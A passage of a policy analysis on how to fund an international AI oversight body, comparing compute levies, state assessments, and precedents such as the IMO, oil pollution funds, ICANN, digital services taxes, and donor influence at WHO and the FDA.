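Christoph also acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could misuse the monitoring to spy on private companies. The article does not settle who would set a worldwide cap. If only some countries took part, a developer could train elsewhere without a permit.

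### Hard cases

If a better algorithm halves the operations needed to train a model, the developer's levy also halves, though the model is just as capable and costs just as much to test. Gordon and Patel warn that this shrinks the base of a training tax. So far, developers seem to have used the compute they save to train larger models, since the compute used in frontier runs has kept growing. Efficiency is more of a problem for safety and for fairness between developers than for revenue. A small team that uses an efficient method, or trains its model on the output of a larger one, may produce something dangerous and owe almost nothing. A levy on all chip-hours also covers the computing used to run models, which is important because a model can now become more capable by working longer on each answer, without more training.

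Splitting a training run across several sites saves money only if small runs are exempt. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari cites a calculation that its developers could have disguised it as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents connected by the ordinary internet. If the threshold applied to a company's total compute for the year, splitting would not help unless the company also hid that the smaller runs were its own. Valenti's electricity charge has a similar rule. It exempts sites below 25 megawatts but counts all of a company's affiliated sites together, so a company gains nothing by building many sites of 24.9 megawatts.

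Critics most often cite weather forecasting, which an exemption for "non-AI" computing would not fully cover because forecasters now use AI. But at the rates for the oversight body, a weather service with 1,000 H100s running half the time would pay only about $13,000 a year on chip-hours, and under Valenti's threshold it would pay nothing. An exemption by size seems better than one by purpose, because an inspector can measure a building's power supply much more reliably than they can determine what its computers are working on.

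Renting chips abroad complicates some levy bases but not others. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a levy on the developer depends on the cloud company identifying its customer and reporting the use. A levy on the site is simpler, because the operator pays and adds the cost to the rent, but it raises nothing if Malaysia has not joined. A levy at sale raises the same amount in either case, because the buyer paid it before the chips arrived. Tracking a chip's location would help show which country's operator owed the levy, but not who was renting the chip. Computers at known places can time how long a chip takes to answer a signal, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years to set up and run such a system with existing technology.

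Secret government facilities would probably not pay a levy that could only be assessed with access to the site. Governments might let inspectors measure a building's heat from space but not see the records inside, and they would almost certainly demand an exemption for military computing. A levy on chip sales would cover chips that these facilities bought on the open market, but not those from a country's own state-controlled factories. The lost income would be manageable. If secret sites held a tenth of the world's compute, everyone else's rate would have to rise by a ninth to raise the same amount. The exemption would be a much bigger problem for oversight, because the exempt tenth might include the most dangerous work.

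A low rate also makes enforcement easier. Ansari argues that hardware security need not be perfect against companies that want to avoid a cost, so long as cheating is more expensive than complying. At 0.3 cents an hour, few companies would think it worth tampering with a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Security would have to be much stronger against a government that wants secrecy for its own sake.

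### Charging states for the compute on their territory

An AI body could bill its member states, rather than companies, according to the AI compute in each country. The model is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which charges its members mostly by the tonnage of the ships on their registers, plus a flat amount and a component based on ability to pay. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are therefore among the largest contributors, although most of their ships belong to owners in other countries.

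In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a large sample of AI clusters and that China had 15 percent. If those shares held for all AI compute, the bills for the oversight body, in millions of dollars, would be:

| | UN scale | Compute key | Compute key, United States absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 150 | – |
| China | 40 | 30 | 120 |
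| All other members | 116 | 20 | 80 |

Under the compute key, the countries whose laboratories the body would inspect would pay the most. But the body would depend on the United States for three-quarters of its income or, without the United States, on China for 60 percent. A ceiling of 22 percent, like the UN's, would bring the American bill back down to $44 million and undo most of the key's effect. A mixed formula, closer to the IMO's, is more practical. If half of the budget were split by national income and half by compute, the United States would pay $97 million, China $35 million and everyone else $68 million. A small country that hosted large data centres for foreign companies would still pay a lot relative to the size of its economy.

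A government could cut its bill by reporting fewer chips than it has or by encouraging companies to build elsewhere. The savings would be small, since $200 million divided among 15 million H100s is about $13 per chip a year. A campus with the computing power of a million H100s would add about $13 million a year to its host's bill, and the host would probably collect far more than that in taxes from it. Under-reporting would harm inspections more than the budget, as it would with a charge on declared models, because inspectors would need the same figures to locate the chips.

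Shipping had to deal with false measurement too. Older rules for tonnage left out spaces that were not permanently closed, so shipbuilders cut small openings in decks and walls, and large areas of cargo space officially disappeared. A convention of 1969 replaced those rules with a standard formula. If V is the volume of all the enclosed spaces in cubic metres, a ship's gross tonnage is

V × (0.2 + 0.02 × log₁₀ V)

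A ship with 100,000 cubic metres of enclosed space therefore measures 30,000 gross tons wherever its owner registers it. The state of registration, or a private inspection company acting on that state's behalf, issues a certificate, and officials in foreign ports can check that the ship matches the certificate.

An AI body would need an equally standard unit, such as an H100-equivalent, and a fixed way of converting faster and slower chips into it. Chip designers respond to definitions much as shipbuilders did. In 2022 Nvidia slowed the connections between chips in its A800 to stay under the limit in American export rules. A formula based on several measures of a chip's performance would be harder to get around than one based on a single measure.

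Shipowners can move their registrations without reducing the IMO's income, because almost every country with a large fleet is a member and the cost passes from one member to another. The charge is also small, at less than 3 pence a ton, since the IMO's budget is roughly £40 million a year and the world's fleet exceeds 1.5 billion gross tons. Registries recover the money through the fees they charge shipowners, so a larger fleet usually earns a government more than it costs. An AI body with a limited membership would not have this protection, because it could not levy compute that moved to a non-member.

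Tonnage is also easier to verify than compute. A merchant ship regularly enters foreign ports, where officials independent of its flag state can inspect it, whereas a data centre stays in the country that declares it. The nearest substitute is for an AI body to compare the government's declaration with exporters' records of how many chips they shipped there. This would not work for a country that makes its own chips.

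## Collecting a levy from companies across borders

An international body can calculate what a company owes from a reliable measure of revenue or compute, but it normally has no power to tax and so cannot make the company pay. Brookings' *Airline Solidarity Contribution* (2016) points out that a global tax would require nearly every country to agree on the same charge or give up some sovereignty to the body imposing it. The EU can charge online platforms for their own supervision only because its members have given it the power to make laws and impose fines.

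Other international bodies get money from companies in one of three ways. States can collect a charge under their own laws and pass the money to the body. A treaty can make companies liable to the body directly, which then bills them. Or companies can agree by contract to pay, because they cannot otherwise enter a market or use a service.

### States collect the money: the airline ticket levy

On 1 July 2006 France added a charge to its existing tax on flights from French airports. A passenger flying within Europe paid €1 in economy class and €10 in business or first class. On longer routes the charges were €4 and €40. Airlines collected the money and paid it to the civil aviation authority, which transferred it to a development account at the French Development Agency. The money never entered the general budget. A decree reserved it for health programmes in developing countries, and most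 of it went to Unitaid.

France's airline-ticket levy raised €162–175 million a year, according to Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023). By August 2012 France had paid €716 million of the proceeds to Unitaid, €125 million towards bonds that finance vaccination and €60 million to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In 2010 the French Court of Audit looked for harm to air traffic and jobs and found none. About 70 percent of passengers paid only €1, and travellers changing planes within 24 hours paid nothing, which protected Paris as a hub.

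Few other countries raised much from the levy. Unitaid counts ten countries that have charged it at some point, including Chile, South Korea and several African states. In 2007 France raised nearly €180 million, while the others together raised about €22 million, by Brookings' estimate. Norway instead gave Unitaid part of the revenue from a carbon tax, and Brazil used its ordinary budget to pay what it thought a ticket levy would have raised. An AI body could also let its members choose how to fund their contributions, so that a country with no AI companies and few AI customers could still contribute.

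Brookings warned early on that nobody knew how binding the promise to pass the money on would be. For the first time, France's finance law for 2025 did not reserve the ticket tax for development, as members of the Assemblée nationale complained in a later amendment. Another amendment puts the money affected at €738 million, from the ticket tax and a tax on financial transactions. The government still budgeted that sum for development, but aid now has to compete with other spending every year. Passengers did not get a tax cut, and Coordination SUD, a network of French aid organisations, estimated that increases in the ticket tax could bring in another €600 million in 2025. In the same year, France helped to launch a coalition of eight countries that plan levies on premium air travel.

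An AI levy of this kind would be quick to start, since each parliament could add it to an existing tax. But a parliament could also redirect the money once the levy raised enough to be worth taking. A treaty could prevent this by making each state owe the international body a fixed sum, whatever happened to the levy. Governments would then just be using the levy to fund their assessed contributions, and the body would again face arrears, as the UN does.

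### Companies pay the body: the oil pollution funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Governments set up the first fund in the 1970s, and the main one now operates under a 1992 convention. Together, the funds have paid out more than £700 million.

Companies that receive oil pay the fund directly. Each member state reports which companies on its territory received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year, and how much each received. The members' assembly decides how much the fund needs for claims and running costs, and the secretariat divides that amount among the companies in proportion to their tonnage.

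If the fund needed £30 million and contributors had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be 2 pence a tonne, and a refinery that imported 10 million tonnes would pay £200,000. The state owes this money only if it has chosen to, but it must ensure under its own law that the company pays. The fund collects nearly everything it bills.

Reporting is the weak point, because the secretariat cannot bill a company it does not know about. Some governments send their figures years late. The convention makes a state liable for losses caused by its failure to report, and members have also agreed to withhold compensation from public authorities in countries whose reports are long overdue. An AI body that relied on governments to report developers' revenue or compute would need similar penalties.

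The United States has never joined the 1992 fund, and China applies the convention only in Hong Kong. The fund works without them because it charges whoever receives the oil in a member state. When a South Korean refinery buys Saudi crude, the refinery pays, so the fund doesn't need the cooperation of the producer or of Saudi Arabia. This is encouraging for AI, whose producers are also concentrated in a few countries that may refuse to join.

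### Payment as a condition of access: internet domain names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the system of internet addresses. A company that wants to run a generic domain such as .com or .shop, or to sell addresses in one, must sign a contract with ICANN and pay its fees. Since 2025 the company that runs the domain has typically paid about 26 cents a year for each address, and the retailer 20 cents. An address often sells for $10 or more. ICANN receives around $140 million a year, almost all of it from these contracts, and no tax authority has to collect it. That is more than two-thirds of the oversight body's budget.

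Companies pay because ICANN can end their contracts, which would remove them from the directory that browsers rely on. Operators of national domains such as .de and .uk do not need such a contract, so they contribute what they choose. Together they give a few million dollars a year for well over 100 million addresses.

Governments could give an AI body similar leverage by law, for example by banning the sale of a frontier model until the body had tested it. The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models want mandatory testing before release, so they may be willing to pass such laws.

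### The shipping emissions charge

The International Maritime Organization has come closer than any other body to a global levy on an industry. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would charge ships above 5,000 gross tons for using dirty fuel. Ships of that size produce about 85 percent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping.

The framework sets two limits on the greenhouse gas that a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy, and both become stricter every year. In 2028 the looser limit is 4 percent below the 2008 average and the stricter one is 17 percent below. For each tonne of emissions between the two limits, the operator pays $100, and for each tonne above the looser limit it pays $380, according to the prices that Lin (2025), in *IMO approves new GHG rules, punishes shipowners using oil bunkers*, reported. An operator can also use credits from cleaner ships. Heavy fuel oil emits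 about 91.6 grams per megajoule, and the limits for 2028 work out at 89.6 and 77.4. A tonne of the fuel contains roughly 40,200 megajoules, so the charge on it would be about

0.08 tonnes × $380 + 0.49 tonnes × $100 ≈ $80

Conventional ship fuel cost about $500 a tonne when governments agreed on these prices.

The IMO explains that operators would pay directly into a fund it manages, not through national treasuries. The fund would reward clean ships and help developing countries, and it was likely to receive $11–13 billion a year. Governments would enforce the charge on ships under their own flags and on foreign ships in their ports. Williams and Sutton (2025) noted in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization’s Net-Zero Framework* that a container ship leaving Rotterdam for the United States would need a certificate covering the whole voyage. A country's shipping lines would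 therefore owe the charge even if the country stayed out of the scheme, unless they sailed only between ports in countries that had also stayed out.

In April 2025 the United States withdrew from the negotiations and threatened to retaliate against any charge on American ships. Saudi Arabia then called a vote, which is unusual at the IMO, and lost it by 63 to 16. China, Brazil, Japan and EU members were among the 63 in favour. Twenty-five countries abstained, including Pacific island states, some of which wanted a levy of $150 on every tonne of emissions. Even a $100 levy on every tonne could have raised $40–60 billion a year, according to *From compromise to consequence*, so supporters had already given up a great deal.

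Formal adoption in October required two-thirds of the votes. The April majority of 80 percent would have been enough, but the American government set out to reduce it. In August four cabinet members, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, called the framework a "global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization". They warned other IMO members that they would "not hesitate to retaliate". Just before the October meeting, the administration said it was considering restricting supporters' port access and visas and imposing port fees, penalties and sanctions on them. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) traces how the threats grew over those six months.

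At the meeting, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia responded with a motion to adjourn for a year. The IMO's legal staff advised that a procedural motion had to be voted on first, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed 57 to 49. Lloyd's List reported that China voted for the delay. Japan abstained, and some delegates blamed "outside pressures" more than the text itself, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025).

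Seas At Risk, an association of environmental groups, cautions that not every country that voted for delay opposed the framework. Still, adoption would have needed 71 votes if the same 106 countries had voted, and only 49 had voted against the delay.

By spring 2026, members were almost evenly split over the framework and its carbon price, with 55 countries in favour and 51 wanting to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework* by IFSMA, an international federation of shipmasters. The IMO's environment committee then let members propose changes to the text they had approved a year earlier, according to the IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026).

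The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not vote on adoption. The United States and Saudi Arabia still led the opposition, and some large flag states had joined them. Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the charge, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

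Members left with a three-page outline for a new legal text. The outline would set one limit at first, then two from a date still to be agreed. A company whose ship missed the limit could invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who expected most of that money to go to profitable projects and to reach small island states last. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could have complicated later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Talks resume in April 2027,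 and the committee could consider adoption again that October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries still supported the two limits and the fund, and blames a handful of governments for the deadlock. One of those governments could close its ports to foreign ships.

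An AI levy would lack several advantages that the shipping charge had. The IMO was amending a treaty whose 108 parties account for 97 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, and it already collected data on ships' fuel. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents most of the world's fleet, welcomed the April deal because it preferred one global rule to many regional ones. No comparable treaty exists for AI, and developers have not asked for a global charge.

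On the other hand, $11 billion is 55 times the budget of the oversight body, and oil exporters have no obvious reason to fight an AI levy. A small levy would largely resolve the American complaint about costs, but not the objection to a UN organisation charging Americans at all.

### Digital services taxes and the UN tax convention

A levy on what developers earn from customers in one country would closely resemble a digital services tax. Governments introduced these taxes because ordinary taxes on profit miss much of what foreign technology companies earn. Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. Facebook, for example, has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there, according to Human Rights Watch.

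Even a company with a local office can shift its profits to another country. Suppose a developer's Spanish subsidiary sells $100 million of subscriptions and pays $95 million to an affiliate in a low-tax country for the right to use the model. Spain can then tax a profit of at most $5 million. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of six large American technology companies that earned nearly half their revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024, but booked only 30 percent of their reported taxes to foreign governments.

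A digital services tax avoids both problems by taking a percentage of the revenue a company earns from local users. In the example, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 million however much the subsidiary paid its affiliate. Britain's 2 percent tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25. Kenya, which has a much smaller market and more trouble collecting from foreign companies, raised only $5 million in 2024 at 1.5 percent. It has since moved to an effective rate of 3 percent, and the old and new taxes together raised $12 million in a fiscal year. The British tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so it probably misses most subscriptions to AI models, and a coalition would need new laws to cover them.

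Whoever collects a levy from foreign companies would also have to expect retaliation. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened other countries that had such taxes with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The threat to chip exports is especially serious for countries that want to build their own AI, because they buy most of their advanced chips from American companies.

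Governments are negotiating a UN tax convention that could strengthen countries' right to tax foreign companies that sell to their residents. African countries have proposed letting a country tax a company if customers pay for or use its services there. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, but the other countries continued and could adopt a text in 2027. The convention would make it easier for its members to tax AI developers' profits and to share the information needed to do so. The revenue would belong to national treasuries, so the convention alone would not fund an AI body. It also would not bind the United States or replace the tax treaties the United States already has with other countries.

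### What a coalition could collect without the United States and China

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither country had joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch. The President of the Republic of Finland lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. (Stanciuc's count of 21 may include the EU.) Those 20 countries, of which Germany has by far the largest economy, produce about 15 percent of world output. With the other 19 EU members, the share would be about 25 percent. But the Commission cannot commit those members to a tax, since EU tax laws generally need unanimous approval.

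The coalition's share of AI sales may be smaller than its share of economic output, because American companies adopted AI early and spend heavily on it. The table therefore uses three possible shares of the latest combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is $131 billion.

| Coalition's share of sales | Sales to its customers | Rate for the oversight body | Rate for the capacity-building fund |
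|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13 billion | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| 15% | $20 billion | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 25% | $33 billion | 0.6% | 3.1% |

The rates needed to pay for the oversight body are all below Britain's 2 percent digital services tax, so even a small coalition could pay for the body from its own markets. The fund would need a rate above 2 percent in every case. Including Google and other developers would lower the required rates.

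Collection would be fairly easy. Foreign companies that sell digital services to EU consumers already charge value-added tax (VAT) at the rate of the customer's country, and can pay it through a single registration. An AI levy could use the same records of where customers live, but it would also need figures for sales to businesses, which usually account for the VAT themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland, which signed the Call, so an Irish court could enforce the debt.

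A developer could refuse to pay and leave the market, but it would give up its share of $20 billion in sales to avoid its share of a $200 million charge. It would more likely raise its prices. When the EU began charging ships for carbon emissions, shipping companies passed the full cost on to customers for nearly 90 percent of the voyages in a sample of more than 500, according to Williams and Sutton. If developers did the same, the coalition's own businesses and consumers would pay for the oversight body through slightly higher AI bills.

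The coalition could also calculate the levy on worldwide revenue and make payment a condition of selling in its markets, much as port inspectors would have checked a ship's whole voyage. The rate for the oversight body would fall to 0.15 percent, but the developers would still owe $200 million in total. Developers with few customers in the coalition would pay a larger share, and the United States would have a better argument that foreigners were taxing American sales, but little else would change.

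Some AI use involves no sale on which the coalition could charge a levy, such as running a downloaded Chinese model or using an unreleased model inside a Californian laboratory. These are also serious gaps in oversight, because a coalition with money for inspectors still could not send them into a laboratory in a country that refused them entry.

A levy on compute would work less well for this coalition. The United States and China hold 90 percent of the AI chips in Epoch AI's sample. If that share holds worldwide, the rest of the world has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. If half of these are in coalition countries and run half the time, funding the oversight body would take a levy of about 6 cents an hour per H100, or 3 percent of the rent, compared with 0.3 cents if every country took part. Cloud companies would also have a reason to build their next data centre outside the coalition,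 whereas developers cannot move their customers.

Retaliation would be a greater danger than evasion. Germany sells the United States well over $100 billion of goods a year, so an extra 1 percent tariff on them would amount to more than $1 billion, at least five times the oversight body's budget. The coalition could lower the risk by taxing its own developers at the same rate, which would make it harder to call the levy discriminatory. It could also present the charge as a fee for testing.

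The body could instead charge buyers, as the oil pollution funds do. Cloud companies and large businesses in member states would report how much they spent on frontier models, and the body would bill those above a threshold. If the billed companies accounted for half of the $20 billion, a 2 percent levy would fund the oversight body. An American developer would owe nothing on its sales, but the local subsidiaries of American cloud companies would still pay.

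A levy to raise $200 million may not be worth the risk of a trade dispute. The 20 governments could pay for the oversight body themselves with about $11 per $1 million of their GDP. The capacity-building fund would cost them about $55 per $1 million, so they would have more reason to charge developers for it, but the United States would also have more reason to object.

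## Whether those who pay gain influence

The 20 governments that signed the Call could pay for an oversight body from their own budgets or by charging developers. The body would get $200 million a year either way, but the source of the money could affect its decisions.

Payers can gain influence over an institution in three ways. They can threaten to stop paying. They can choose what their money is for, so that the institution does more of whatever attracts funding. And if the institution's income rises with the size of an industry, it has a reason to want that industry to grow, even if no company asks it for a favour.

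| Kind of income | Threat to stop paying | Choice of purpose | Interest in a larger base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Weak for most members, strong for the largest | Shared among members, who vote on the budget | Very weak |
| Unrestricted donations | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless the donor's wealth comes from AI |
| Earmarked donations | Strong | Strong | Weak, with the same exception |
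| Levy, apportioned | Weak if states enforce it | Weak, unless payers negotiate the terms | Weak |
| Levy, at a fixed rate | Weak if states enforce it | Weak, unless payers negotiate the terms | Strong |
| Service fees | Strong if payers can go elsewhere | Strong | Rises with the number of services sold |

The last column matters most for a body that may have to slow AI down. Suppose the body receives 0.15 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, or about $200 million a year. If the companies' revenue was about to double and the body ordered a pause that kept it flat, the body would forgo another $200 million a year. An apportioned charge would raise $200 million with or without the pause, as long as the developers could still pay.

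The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US federal regulator of savings banks, was funded by fees that rose with the assets of the banks it supervised, and a bank could leave its supervision by changing its type of licence. Washington Mutual, the largest of these banks, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Senate investigators later found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there since 2004 without forcing it to correct them. The fees may not have been the main cause of this leniency, since regulators with other kinds of funding also missed the financial crisis. But they gave the agency reason to go easy on its largest payer, because it would collect more if the bank grew and would lose the fees if the bank switched regulators.

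### Threats to stop paying

In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization applied to join the World Health Organization as a state. US Secretary of State James Baker said he would recommend ending all US contributions to any international organisation that changed the PLO's status, and WHO's members put off the application. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, faced a similar threat and admitted Palestine anyway. The United States stopped paying at once, and UNESCO lost 22 percent of its regular budget.

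Both threats covered assessed contributions, so compulsory dues do not protect an institution from a large member willing to break the rules. These dues do help with governments that want to remain in good standing, as WHO's recent history shows.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reminded members in May 2026 that voluntary contributions had grown from 20 percent of its budget in 1950 to 80 percent by 2017, most of it earmarked (People's Health Movement, 2026). In 2022 members agreed to raise their assessed contributions from 16 percent of the budget in 2020–21 to half of the core budget by 2030–31 (PAHO, *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, 2022). They have since approved two increases of 20 percent each, the second in May 2025, when they also adopted a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, which WHO had cut from $5.3 billion (WHO, 2025).

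Nobody objected to the second increase in WHO membership fees in the final vote, though China had been one of only two states to oppose it at an earlier board meeting (Health Policy Watch, *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*). Germany's delegate called the increase "the best vaccination against the highest financial risk that WHO faces", meaning the WHO's dependence on very few donors (Anderson, 2025, *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*).

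By then the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that the announcement immediately ended several agreements for voluntary contributions, of which $259 million was unspent. WHO also concluded that it would probably never receive the outstanding American dues, and cut its expected assessed income for the two years from $1,148 million to $887 million. The $261 million loss in compulsory contributions was therefore slightly larger than the loss of unspent voluntary ones. The United States has since lost its vote at the 2027 Assembly for not paying, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, though this penalty matters little to a government that has already left.

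Germany remained a member but halved its contribution, and in the speech of May 2026 Tedros wore a German flag pin while asking it to restore the money. Yet Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* that Germany's assessed contribution was due to rise slightly in a draft budget that cut other spending on global health. A finance minister who needs savings will usually cut donations first, because that breaks no rule.

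Raising the assessed share can also replace one large payer with another. China now pays the most in assessed contributions to WHO, about $138 million a year, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). That is just over 20 percent of the official total, but roughly a quarter of the $537 million or so that WHO expected to receive in assessed contributions for 2026 without the United States.

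### Covid and China's contributions

Curl mentions a more serious charge by some observers that WHO was slow to declare Covid-19 a global health emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. If they were right, this would be an example of a donor influencing a safety decision.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to recommend declaring COVID-19 an international emergency. Tedros, the director-general, declared one on 30 January. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting, which would make the declaration about a week late.

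But China had very little voluntary money to withdraw. It gave WHO about $86 million in 2018–19, of which only about $10 million was voluntary, less than 0.2 percent of WHO's budget. In the same two years, the United States gave $893 million, about 15 percent of the budget, and the Gates Foundation gave $531 million, according to Euronews figures cited in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024). WHO might have hoped for larger Chinese donations in future, but there is no good evidence that this affected the decision.

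A more likely explanation is that WHO needed China's cooperation. It could not send experts to Wuhan without permission, and it depended on Chinese officials for data. In recordings of internal meetings that the Associated Press obtained, WHO officials complained about missing information while the organisation was praising China in public. In 2014, WHO staff had similarly worried that declaring an Ebola emergency would anger African governments, which were not large donors either.

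Better funding rules can protect an AI inspectorate from donors, but a government or developer that controls access to models would still have leverage over it.

### Choosing what the money is for

In March 2025 WHO had, or expected to have, 96 percent of the money for its main two-year budget, yet it forecast a shortfall of $317 million for salaries. Donors had earmarked most of the money for particular purposes. The programme on universal health coverage, which includes most of the work on specific diseases, had 102 percent of its budget, while the programme on health emergencies had 60 percent. WHO could not move earmarked money between them. Ten contributors supplied 57 percent of all its funds.

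Donors can shape an organisation by choosing which work to fund, without threatening anyone. If several governments paid an AI body to test whether models can help make biological weapons and none paid for tests of financial fraud, the body would become expert in the first and ignore the second. A developer might prefer to pay for training courses that use its own products.

Earmarking also makes work more expensive. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compares earmarked projects with projects paid for from general funds, allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years. It covers 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. Each organisation's evaluators had rated how well it designed and supervised its projects,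 and the paper converts those ratings to a common scale from 1 to 6.

At the World Bank, earmarked projects were rated 0.06 points lower than other projects and cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise. The researchers attribute this to the extra time staff have to spend raising money, looking after donors and writing reports for them. The difference in ratings is little more than 1 percent of the scale's range, so the higher cost matters more. If supervision normally took 5 percent of a $1 billion capacity-building fund, earmarking the whole fund would raise the supervision bill from $50 million to $75 million.

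Donors may earmark money for projects that are difficult to begin with, or that they favour for political reasons. To separate the effect of this selection from that of earmarking, Heinzel and colleagues used donors' preference for some types of World Bank loan over others. The share of earmarked projects within a loan type helps predict whether a given project is earmarked. The researchers argue that this share is otherwise unrelated to the project's performance, once they control for how well the other projects of that type did. The results held in this test, which is valid only if that argument is correct.

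The fall in ratings was statistically significant at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The study also found no robust effect on whether projects achieved their goals. Its evidence that earmarking wastes staff time is therefore stronger than its evidence that earmarking ruins projects.

Unrestricted funding may also have drawbacks. Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria (2025), in *Core funding and the performance of international organizations*, argue that UN Development Programme (UNDP) projects with more unrestricted money do worse at delivering outputs, the immediate products of a project. But the Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* summarises research in which unrestricted UNDP funding was associated with improvements in local human development and earmarked funding was not. Donors that monitor projects closely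 may get the outputs they paid for without much improvement in local people's lives.

### Drug companies and their regulator

The best evidence on industry fees comes from drug regulation. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, which are now generally ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. An application with clinical data costs more than $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

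Congress's audit office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.10 percent of those approved in the eight years before the law took effect to 3.47 percent of those approved in the eight years after.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before each deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere between 1.3 and 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data.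 In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used richer data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Longer follow-up shows a similar but weaker pattern. A 2014 study in Health Affairs compared 748 drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the newer drugs had received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21% of the older ones. Part of the increase could have come from better monitoring, or from companies launching more drugs first in the United States, so that side effects were discovered in patients there.

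Defenders of the fees point to the benefits of earlier access. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against an extreme upper limit of 56,000 lost through drugs that the FDA later withdrew. Defenders can also argue that a company owes its fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Congress sets the total to be raised in fees, so one more approval changes how companies split that total more than it changes the FDA's income. In an earlier study, Carpenter found that faster reviews came from more staff, with no sign that it mattered whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

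Defenders of the FDA's user fees seem right that the fees did not simply buy approvals, but drug companies did gain influence over the terms. The law authorizing the fees comes up for renewal every five years, and each time the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before Congress votes. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring those already on sale, so the money went to the work that companies wanted done faster.

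AI developers would probably ask for deadlines too, because a rival can overtake a model that spends months in testing. An oversight body could agree to publish its findings by a set date without agreeing to clear the model by then. It should also be free to spend the money on examining models already in use.

Curl's proposed audit fee would give developers much less power, because it would cover less than 5 percent of the oversight body's budget and less than 1 percent of the capacity-building fund's. If one of the roughly 45 companies refused to pay, the body would lose only $200,000.

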